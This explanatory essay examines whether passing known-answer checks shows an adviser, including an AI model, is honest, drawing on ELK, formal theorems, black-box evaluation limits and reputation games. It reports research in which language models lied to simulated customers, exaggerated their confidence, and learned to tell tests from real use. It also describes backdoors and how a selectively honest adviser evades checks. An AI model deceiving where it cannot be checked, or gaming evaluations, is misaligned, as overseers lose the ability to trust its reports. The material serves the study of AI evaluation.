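# Testing an Untrusted Adviser with Questions Whose Answers Are Already Known

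## Checking an adviser only on what you already know

In a known-answer check, a questioner asks an adviser a question that the questioner already knows the correct answer to. Examiners do this to candidates, and AI developers do it when they run a model on a benchmark with an answer key. The questioner, who may be a person or an organization, uses the check to decide whether to rely on the adviser for answers the questioner doesn't have. The adviser may be a human expert, an informant, a firm, a program or an AI model.

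The method can fail when the adviser is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with the questioner's. Such an adviser can practice selective honesty, answering truthfully where the questioner might catch a lie and dishonestly elsewhere when doing so serves its aims.

Suppose a questioner asks an adviser 1,000 questions, checks the 100 whose answers the questioner already knows, and finds all 100 correct. An honest and competent adviser would earn that score, but so would one that could pick out the 100, answered them truthfully, and gave false answers to 50 of the other 900 to serve its own purposes. How strong the score is as evidence depends on how likely each kind of adviser was to produce it.

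### Four kinds of question

Besides the 100 questions with known answers, the list contains some that the questioner could pay to settle by ordering a laboratory test, commissioning a survey or sending somebody to look. Doing this for all 900 would be too expensive, which is why the questioner needs an adviser. But the questioner can pay to check a few after the adviser has answered.

Other questions are hard to answer but easy to check, so the adviser's motives hardly matter. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 requires a search, but if the adviser gives 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check them. Similarly, a proof-checking program can verify each step of a formal proof, no matter who wrote it or why.

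The definition of "easy to check" needs to be strict because people now often use another AI model as the checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that developers judge such checkers by average performance, which can hide systematic failures, such as a tendency to favour answers for their position or length. A misaligned adviser could target those failures. The paper therefore accepts a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below some bound whatever strategy the adviser uses. Checking a multiplication meets this condition, but relying on a grader that favours long answers does not.

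The remaining questions are those whose answers the questioner cannot check at all, even after acting on them. One example is whether a patient who had an operation would have recovered without it. Access to the data does not always help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging feeds to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone's AI but cannot interpret the laser points, and so cannot check what the AI reports about the shape and distance of objects.

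### Accuracy and honesty

The truth, what an adviser believes, and what the adviser says can all differ. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as agreement between belief and truth, and a lie as a statement that departs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it. A known-answer check compares the statement with the truth without measuring the belief, so it does not show whether a wrong answer comes from ignorance or from a lie.

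Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it gives the value the adviser thinks most probable. An adviser with limited knowledge can always answer honestly but often can't answer truthfully. They also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for an adviser that is capable enough and in a position to work out the answer, which is why rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

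More knowledgeable AI models are not necessarily more honest. Ren and colleagues put models in situations that gave them a reason to state a falsehood, then asked about the same facts in neutral terms to establish what the models believed. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are long out of date, but a test that scores correct answers still mostly measures knowledge.

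*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) separates belief from statement inside a single model. The researchers trained a model to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and in some runs it came to answer that conclusions followed when they did not. Before this training, they had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. In the ten models whose honesty had collapsed, the classifier still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 92 to 99% of the time, which showed that the distinction remained inside the models even though their answers had changed. However, the classifier's original cutoff no longer separated the two reliably. It labelled 55 to 98% of the invalid conclusions valid, as the models themselves did.

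The difference matters for how a questioner should respond to error. Suppose an honest adviser is nearly perfect on easy questions and right 70% of the time on hard ones. If the 100 questions with known answers are all easy and the other 900 are all hard, it will pass the check and then give 270 wrong answers. A selectively honest adviser might also give 270 wrong answers. The questioner can find the honest adviser's weakness by testing it on harder questions with known answers. Harder checks help with the selectively honest adviser only if it fails to notice that they are checks, because it lies when the questioner can't detect it, however easy or hard it finds the question.

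### What selective honesty requires

An adviser can be selectively honest only if it has a motive to mislead, some idea of what the questioner can check, and the skill to answer accordingly.

Taxi drivers in a city the passenger doesn't know have all of these, and Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, studied them in a field experiment in Athens. Incompetence is rarely a plausible explanation for a detour, whereas it is harder to rule out in studies of mechanics and doctors. The drivers also had a clear motive to take detours, because they kept what they earned. In the study's working paper, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) estimated that a driver earned about €0.37 for each minute of a daytime detour, compared with €0.16 for a minute in a traffic jam.

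Undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. Some simply named the destination in Greek. Others added, still in Greek, that they did not know the city, and a third group said the same in English, which suggested that they did not know the national fare rules either. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, and took the other passengers on detours about twice as long on average. About one in five of the apparent foreigners was overcharged, compared with roughly 5% of Greek speakers, whether or not they seemed to know the city. Drivers therefore tended to cheat on whichever part of the service, the route or the fare, the passenger seemed unable to judge. Most drivers were honest, whichever type of passenger they carried. Because each passenger met a different driver, the experiment shows a pattern across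 drivers, not whether any one driver would treat different passengers differently.

The passengers in Athens told the drivers what they did not know. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which the adviser was not told what the customer did not know. Eighteen AI models played customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model in neutral terms what the customer was owed. They scored only the cases it got right, so that a later denial could not come from ignorance. Then they gave the model a private business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. They also varied how readily the simulated customer checked the agent's claims, without telling the model.

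On average the models lied in about a quarter of cases, whether the customer was trusting or suspicious. GPT-5.5 told no lies, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. The models would have benefited from adjusting to the customer, because among the eleven that lied most, suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%. The models could perhaps have inferred from the conversation whether the customer was suspicious, so the similar rates suggest that they either didn't notice or didn't use this to decide when to be honest.

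Skill is the easiest requirement to overlook. An adviser has to know the right answer to be sure of avoiding it, since an ignorant one that tries to mislead will sometimes give the right answer by accident. Its false answers also have to be consistent with its true ones. If some of the 900 questions concern the same facts as the 100, a careless lie will contradict something the questioner knows.

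An AI does not have to be plotting anything to be reliable only where it can be checked. Friedl and colleagues imagine training an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The AI could fit that training equally well by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, so an AI that has learned to report what the engineer would say will be reliable only on code the engineer can judge correctly.

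### The doctor, the quack and the eclipse

Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) raises this problem. Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what is and is not knowledge. Socrates grants him the definition and asks what use it would be (170a to 171c). Someone with this knowledge could tell that a doctor knows something, but the doctor's knowledge is of health and disease, which belong to medicine. Testing the doctor would mean taking cases of illness and judging whether he speaks truly and acts rightly in them, which requires medical knowledge. So only another doctor, not a layman, can tell a real doctor from a man who does not know medicine but "pretends or thinks he does".

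Socrates' phrase covers both people who lie about their knowledge and people who are sincerely mistaken about it. The difference doesn't affect his argument, but it would matter a good deal to a patient. The argument leaves out two cases. One is a tester with partial knowledge, such as someone who knows 100 answers out of 1,000. The other is a competent doctor who lies. He would pass any examination his colleagues set him and could still sell his patients operations they do not need.

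The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the *Charmides* and asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot judge its truth and exoteric if the novice can. Goldman argues that a novice can check an expert's record even on statements that once required expertise, because the same statement can be esoteric from one position and exoteric from another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner who could not have named the remedy can watch it start up again after the repair. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, particularly when there are thousands of possible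 answers, is unlikely to have been lucky.

Better instruments, like the passing of time, can show whether an answer was right. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Friedl and colleagues recount that in September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, one degree from its calculated position.

This partly helps the questioner with 1,000 questions. Some of the 900 will become checkable later, so an adviser who wants to lie safely must guess which. But the guess is often easy, since anyone who predicts an eclipse knows that people will check on the day. Goldman also treats a good record as evidence of expertise, a fund of knowledge the novice lacks, and deals with dishonesty separately, under interests and biases. There he advises that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other deserves more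 trust.

He adds that interests can distort sincere opinions, and cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Those figures do not show that anybody lied, but to the questioner sincere bias can look just like selective honesty, because in both cases the errors favour the adviser.

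*No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* (2024) argues that criteria like Goldman's are useful for choosing an expert but cannot rescue the novice from scepticism, because applying them well enough to do that would itself take expertise. The objection seems strong against judging an expert's arguments, but weaker against the eclipse, which the novice only has to be there to see.

### Where the positions part

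Sceptics hold that a perfect score on the 100 is no evidence about the other 900, because a selectively honest adviser would have earned it too. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training: if a training method does not favour any of the AIs that perform perfectly in training over the others, it cannot guarantee an honest one, even when all the feedback was correct. Their result leaves open how often such training produces an honest AI anyway. Those who would hide or randomise the checks reply that an adviser cannot treat the 100 differently if it cannot identify them. Others think an adviser who tells the truth on 100 questions probably has a general habit of honesty that would carry over to the rest. Some would stop trying to establish trust and look for rules of use that keep the questioner safe even if the adviser is lying.

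Much of this disagreement is about whether the adviser can recognise a check, whether its honesty on checks carries over to other questions, and whether anyone can obtain correct answers to hard questions. If the adviser can recognise a check, hiding the checks has failed and the sceptic's case is at its strongest. The score is then useful only if honesty carries over anyway. The availability of correct answers to hard questions affects both of the other issues. If the 100 known answers are all to easy questions, the adviser may recognise the checks by their easiness, and nobody learns whether its honesty extends to the hard questions, which are the reason for having an adviser.

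## The argument that passed checks reveal nothing about a strategic adviser

The sceptic's case rests on Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how far new evidence should change a probability. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If an honest adviser and a selectively honest one are both certain to pass every check, the ratio is 1. A questioner who initially saw a 20% chance of misalignment should therefore keep that estimate, however many checks the adviser passes.

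The arithmetic is beyond dispute. What one can dispute is whether a selectively honest adviser really is certain to pass.

### The slip rate

Such an adviser might take a check for a real question and lie on it. The chance that it lies on any one check is its slip rate, e. If its slips are independent of each other, it passes n checks with probability (1 − e)^n. Because the honest adviser always passes, this is also the likelihood ratio. With p for the questioner's initial probability of misalignment, Bayes' rule gives:

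Probability of misalignment after n passed checks = p(1 − e)^n / [p(1 − e)^n + (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 advisers, 20 of them misaligned, each face 300 checks. If e is zero, all 100 pass, and the chance that a given adviser is misaligned stays at 20%. If e is 1%, each misaligned adviser has about a 5% chance of passing every check, so on average one of the 20 does. That leaves 80 honest advisers and one misaligned one, so an adviser that passed has about a 1.2% chance of being misaligned.

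| Slip rate | Chance of misalignment after 300 passed checks | Passed checks needed to bring it down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | No number is enough |
| 0.01% | 19.5% | About 32,000 |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | About 3,200 |
| 1% | 1.2% | About 320 |

The dispute is therefore about whether e is zero, or so close to zero that the questioner will run out of checks first. A developer can ask an AI model 32,000 questions in an afternoon, far more than anyone could ask a surgeon in that time.

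Honest mistakes don't change the ratio if both kinds of adviser know equally much, because ignorance lowers their chances of a perfect score by the same factor. But a wrong answer no longer proves that the adviser is dishonest, since an honest adviser could have given it.

The slip rate depends on how often the adviser fails to recognise a check and how often it lies when it thinks a question is real. The adviser that gave false answers to 50 of 900 unchecked questions did so at a rate of 5.6%. If it could not tell the 100 checks from the rest and lied on them at the same rate, it would have a 0.3% chance of a perfect score. If it recognised 95% of the checks, its slip rate would be 0.28% and its chance of a perfect score would be 76%.

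An adviser can therefore lower its slip rate without getting any better at spotting checks. It can lie less often, or lie only on questions whose answers nobody could know, such as whether a patient would have recovered without the operation. If it lies only on those questions, it has to give up every other lie, but it runs almost no risk of being caught.

The questioner doesn't know e either. Suppose the questioner thinks a misaligned adviser is equally likely to be one that never slips or one that slips on 1% of checks. After 300 passed checks, the chance of misalignment is 11.6%. Further checks can help rule out a misaligned adviser that sometimes slips, but not one that never does, so they can't bring the chance below 11.1%.

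### Eliciting latent knowledge

A liar needs skill or restraint to keep its slip rate at zero, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an answerer that can do so without either.

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with sensors and machinery. An AI operates the machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same in each case.

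To forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its workings. The researchers want to extract that information by training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. But two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video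 would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers whenever that person would be right.

The human simulator therefore has a slip rate of zero on any check whose answer a person could have worked out from the video. It passes these checks without needing to recognise them and without intending to mislead anybody. Hiding the checks among the real questions wouldn't expose it, because it treats all questions alike. To expose it, the questioner needs a question that people watching the video would get wrong, and must know the right answer from another source.

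Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out, if a trainer marks even one answer wrongly, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the marks, but "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" still does.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to separate the two reporters. One was to have a person run the vault, deliberately fool other people watching, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that simulated those watching would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right and still miss a trick that depended on physics no human knows. Another way was to have AI assistants teach people what the vault's AI had learned, so that they could label harder cases. However, training might produce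 knowledge much faster than anything resembling science could explain it to people, and even the best-informed human would then lag behind.

They also looked for ways to favour the direct translator even if both reporters gave the same answers in training. Preferring simpler reporters might help, because the translator only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, finding "the diamond" in it may be more complicated than simulating a person. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers would vary as required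 without being any more honest.

### The formal version

Friedl and colleagues express this mathematically. They represent the AI's surroundings as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which affect which. Some variables are latent, meaning the person asking can't observe them directly. In their example, an AI answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but whether the sun was shining is latent. An evaluator scores each answer against its own best guess. They generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", an AI that always gives the answer the evaluator believes, whether the evaluator is a person or some other mechanism.

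Their Theorem 5.1 covers training in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the AI can predict from what it observes that the evaluator's verdict will differ from the most probable truth. An engineer who always approves code with a certain subtle fault makes learnable mistakes, whereas one who occasionally presses the wrong key does not. According to the theorem, every "robustly capable" AI in such training, meaning one that gets the best possible expected score in all circumstances, is an evaluation simulator. Where the engineer is predictably wrong, the AI can get the best score only by giving the engineer's answer instead of its own.

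The theorem also requires that the best way of answering depend on circumstances, so that an AI can't score perfectly without learning how its environment works. The AI's answer also must not affect its score by changing the world, which excludes plenty of real advice, such as a doctor's recommendation that the evaluator judges by how the patient fares. The result covers "almost all" environments that meet these conditions, rather than all of them. No real system is robustly capable in this sense, although a strong one may come close on the questions it trained on.

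Errors in an answer key can favour a dishonest adviser. Suppose three of the 300 answers in the key are wrong in ways that an able adviser could predict. An honest adviser who knows the subject will score 297, and one that says what the questioner believes will score 300. A perfect score is then evidence against honesty, which is worse for the questioner than a likelihood ratio of 1.

Theorem 5.2, from the previous section, concerns perfect feedback and a training method that is indifferent between all AIs that score perfectly. Its only other assumption is that the evaluator would be wrong in some circumstances outside training. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Exactly the same behaviour is best for both as long as the evaluator is right. An AI that always pursues the second goal therefore scores perfectly in training, and an indifferent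 method may produce it. That AI then gives wrong answers when the evaluator is wrong. The proof does not use the conditions on the environment that Theorem 5.1 requires.

Friedl and colleagues make the trainer's task easier by assuming that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning to both. They acknowledge that an advanced AI might not share our concepts, which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

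Theorem 5.2 depends entirely on indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, the method might output either AI. Because this describes only the developers' knowledge, an actual training method could still lean heavily towards honest AIs, or away from them, without the developers knowing it.

### What black-box tests can miss

The argument so far has been about which adviser will result from training. Two papers from February 2026 cover what a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, can reveal about a given adviser.

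Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, imagines a safe AI model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on certain "trigger" inputs. A tester puts m randomly drawn test questions to one of them and estimates how much harm it would do in real use. The quantities that matter are:

- ε, the probability that a test question is a trigger
- δ, the probability that an input in real use is a trigger
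- L, how much worse the unsafe model's results are on triggers than elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1

Whatever method of estimation the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that all m test questions miss the triggers. It has the same form as the likelihood ratio above, with ε in place of the slip rate. When every question misses, the two models give the same results, so the tester can only guess between them and is wrong half the time. The harm the two models would do in real use differs by at least δL, so a wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least δL/2. Multiplying that error by the one-half chance of a wrong guess gives the formula's factor of 1/4.

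Suppose that triggers make up a share ε = 0.1% of test questions and 50% of real use, and that L is 1. The lower bound on the error is about 9 percentage points after 300 test questions and 0.6 percentage points after 3,000. The first trigger takes 1,000 questions to appear on average, and 2,996 questions give a 95% chance of at least one. So the bound is substantial only while the number of tests is small compared with 1/ε.

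All of this can happen without a scheming adviser. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter.

Srivastava constructs models against which a tester gains nothing by choosing each question in light of earlier answers, because the triggers are scattered so randomly that every question is equally likely to hit one. The minimum error is then (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound is tiny because the triggers are as rare in use as in testing. With ε at 0.1% and 100 questions, it is about 0.02 of a percentage point. To make triggers common in use but practically impossible for such a tester to find, Srivastava has to assume that whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks.

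The other paper, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), treats the problem as one of identifiability, the statistical question of whether data could ever single out one hypothesis. Its theorem assumes that the tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the AI can vary its behaviour according to signs that it is being tested, and that there are two possible AIs that behave alike in the tested situations and differently elsewhere. It follows that no test confined to those situations can tell the two apart. This is true, but the third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion.

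The paper's more useful result limits how differently an AI can behave in tests and in real use, depending on how much information its surroundings carry about which of the two it is in. A full bit would let it tell them apart with certainty. If the surroundings carry only a hundredth of a bit, the probability of any given kind of behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most about 12 percentage points. An adviser in that position that lied on 20% of real questions would have to lie on at least 8% of the checks, and would have practically no chance of passing 300 of them. The bound would still allow an adviser that lied on 5% of real questions to be truthful on every check. The result therefore gives some support for hiding the checks, provided that the adviser has little information about whether it is being tested and lies fairly often.

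Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Visible guardrails were always present in the tests, but only half the time in use. An agent programmed to take risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails failed in 0.008% of test runs, compared with 0.009% for one programmed to be careful everywhere. In use, the risky agent failed 48% of the time and the careful one 0.024%.

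One objection is that training tends to find simple solutions, and that "behave well if this is a test" is more complicated than "behave well". In reply, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new questions with the same instructions, it chose the right label every time. This shows that a model can easily learn such a rule when someone sets out to teach it, but not that training for good behaviour would produce the rule without anyone intending it. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model chose the right label only 16% of the time, and it correctly labelled real use in just one of 1,440 cases. A larger model might well cope better with rewording.

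The problem is worse if the party that trains the adviser is hostile. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can give it a hidden way of changing its answers that no efficient test will detect. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a defender can reconstruct a hidden condition if the attacker installed it only through the labels on training data and the defender has access to the model's internals and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

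### From possible to probable

Each of these results shows either that certainty is impossible or that a bad case exists, but not that the bad case is likely. Srivastava says that the bounds come from worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Santos-Grueiro denies that testing is useless or that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception.

Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case method. One side proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the other looks for a conceivable situation in which it would fail. Finding one is enough to reject the proposal, "regardless of how likely that is". They thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since translating the predictor's latent knowledge may be the most natural way to answer. Experiments are needed to find out how often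 that happens.

Taken by itself, the argument from identifiability would undermine every prediction from past observations, because any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses that disagree about everything else. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years fits both the hypothesis that it will hold tomorrow and the hypothesis that it will not. Engineers still give its record weight because they know of no mechanism that would make it stand for exactly as long as they have been watching. The sceptic therefore needs a specific reason to take the bad hypothesis seriously. One such reason is that a strategic adviser gains from behaving well when watched. If the adviser is an AI trained on human judgements, another is that training rewards the human simulator just as much as the direct translator.

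These are reasons for starting with a substantial p, and when e is zero, the questioner has only p to go on. If p is 20% before the checks, it stays at 20% after them, and if it is one in a million, it stays at one in a million. So even if the checks reveal nothing, it doesn't follow that the adviser is probably lying. The taxi drivers in Athens had the motive and the opportunity to cheat passengers who didn't know the city, but most of them were honest.

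The questioner also learns more from the checks than the bare argument implies. A perfect score rules out advisers that lie indiscriminately and makes ignorance of the tested material unlikely. When e is zero, though, it cannot rule out a capable adviser that lies selectively.

Sceptics can answer that even a low probability of disaster is too high when the stakes are great enough. Christiano and colleagues give a similar reason for studying the worst case: a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. To anyone facing that risk, a proof that passed checks can't guarantee honesty matters even if dishonesty is unlikely. Most questioners can tolerate some risk, and they need an estimate of e, which none of these theorems provides.

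## How a dishonest or ignorant adviser can earn a good track record

A dishonest adviser can earn a good track record by choosing when to lie, and an ignorant one can sometimes earn one by giving its answers as probabilities. A questioner who can't estimate an adviser's slip rate might rely on such a record, waiting to see whether the adviser's answers turn out to be right. Investors eventually find out whether a share went up, and generals find out whether the attack came where a spy said it would. The record looks like better evidence than a score on known-answer checks because it covers questions the questioner couldn't answer at the time, so a lie could have gained the adviser something.

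### Telling the truth until it pays to stop

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a questioner who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. In each period the adviser learns something the questioner needs to know and reports it, truthfully or not. The questioner acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. A friend tells the truth. An enemy gains what the questioner loses, but if it lies, the questioner stops trusting it. The stakes vary from period to period, so the enemy tells the truth while they are low and lies once they are high enough.

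In one example, the questioner asks the adviser two yes-or-no questions, the first with a stake of 1 and the second with a stake of 10. A questioner who acts on an answer wins the stake from the enemy if the answer is true and loses it to the enemy if it is false. After one lie the questioner ignores the adviser, and neither side gains anything more.

| Enemy's plan | First question | Second question | Enemy's total |
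|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 | +10 | 9 |

The enemy does better by answering the first question truthfully and lying on the second. If the questioner initially thought there was a 20% chance that the adviser was an enemy, a true first answer doesn't change that estimate, since a friend would have given the same answer. Trusting the adviser is still a good bet overall. The questioner gains 1 on the first question and an average of 6 on the second, although one adviser in five will lie and make the questioner lose 10.

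If the first stake rises to 6, the enemy gets 6 by lying on the first question but only 4 by waiting, so it lies immediately. A true first answer then proves that the adviser is a friend. In this example the enemy waits only if the second stake is more than twice the first, so the questioner needs to know the stakes to judge how much a true answer reveals about the adviser.

A known-answer check has the lowest possible stakes. Because the questioner already has the answer, a hostile adviser loses nothing by telling the truth and gains nothing by lying, so it will pass any check it recognises.

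Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a board that must fill a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. A rival is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he doesn't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term, it would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it can do better by appointing the rival, because even if he has other aims, he follows the board's policy for the first three terms to keep the job. He follows it half the time in the fourth term and does as he likes in the fifth.

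The three good terms leave the board's estimate at one in three. Only a good fourth term raises it, to one in two, because the fourth term is the first in which a rival with other aims might have revealed them. Even so, the board expects about 4.2 from this arrangement, compared with 2.5 from appointing the safe candidate every time. The prospect of reappointment makes a rival with other aims useful to the board, but it doesn't change what he will do in his last term.

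### Raising the stakes gradually

A questioner who controls the stakes can use this against an enemy. Suppose the stakes in the two-question example start at 1 and rise by half with each question, to 1.5, 2.25 and so on. An enemy that lies on the first question gains 1. If it waits for the second, it nets 0.5. If it waits for the third, it ends up losing 0.25, because it loses more by answering the first two truthfully than it gains from the lie. So it lies on the first question, where the lie does the least harm.

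Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found a similar pattern in a reversed version of Sobel's problem, where the person receiving the advice may have hidden aims. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes start small and grow. The larger the conflict, the smaller they start and the faster they grow. They grow at a rate that leaves a receiver with hidden aims indifferent between behaving well and exploiting the adviser's trust, so such a receiver sometimes reveals those aims early.

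This method works only if telling the truth harms the enemy's interests. Otherwise, the enemy will wait for higher stakes, however gradually they rise. The questioner must also be able to keep the stakes from jumping, which is hard when the adviser is there for emergencies.

An adversary can also build a reputation for ignorance. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have a secret source. If she has one, she avoids acting on it so that her target thinks she knows nothing and becomes less careful. Eventually the temptation to use the information becomes too strong, and using it reveals that she has a source.

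### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's model, one lie exposes the enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and market gurus, who can move prices with misleading announcements. Because even an honest insider is sometimes wrong, the public can't be sure that a false announcement was a lie, so a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

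Suppose an honest insider's predictions are right 80% of the time, and a dishonest insider has equally good information but says the opposite of what it believes 10% of the time. The dishonest insider will be right 74% of the time. A wrong prediction is only 1.3 times as likely from the dishonest insider as from the honest one, so it would raise a 20% suspicion of dishonesty to about 25%. Even if the public knew both percentages, the evidence against the dishonest insider would take about 285 announcements on average to reach 20 to 1. If the insiders' information were perfect, the first lie would prove dishonesty, and it would come after about ten announcements.

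A questioner should therefore prefer known-answer checks that an honest adviser would almost never get wrong. But these are often the easy questions, which an adviser may be most likely to recognise as checks.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents that report their confidence. A user can do a task herself, at some cost, or pay an agent to attempt it. The agent earns its fee even if it fails. It knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The researchers proved that in a two-period version, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the agent could safely exaggerate.

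The user also sees how well the agent does a task only if she delegates it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence, so that she does the task herself. Its record then covers only the tasks on which it was willing to be judged.

When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour eliminated 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. Even a user who understood exactly how the model reported could not have recovered most of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. But the model seemed to underestimate how secure its reputation was, and it bluffed less than the theory predicted when the best strategy was always to claim high confidence.

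### Forecasting rain without knowing anything about the weather

All these advisers know more than the questioner. Whether an adviser who knows nothing is easier to catch depends on how the questioner scores the answers.

A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow can't be proved wrong by tomorrow's weather. The usual solution is to check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. This check does catch some bad forecasters. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, cite Philip Tetlock's study of pundits between 1985 and 2005, in which optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

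The pundits, however, were not trying to pass a calibration test. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can tell people which days it will rain.

The second forecaster still needs to know that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster does not need even that knowledge. By choosing forecasts partly at random, anyone can be almost certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

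Randomness helps a forecaster even against an opponent who controls the weather and wants to embarrass them. If the opponent can predict each forecast, they can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts will be badly wrong. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin each morning to choose between 49% and 51%, and the opponent has to choose the weather before the toss, it will rain about equally often after both forecasts in the long run. If it rains about half the time, both forecasts are accurate to within about a percentage point. If it rains more often, the forecaster sees this in the record and moves to higher numbers.

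The full proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the opponent. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including any probabilities in it, they could announce the resulting chance of rain each day and be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every plan, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one the opponent has chosen.

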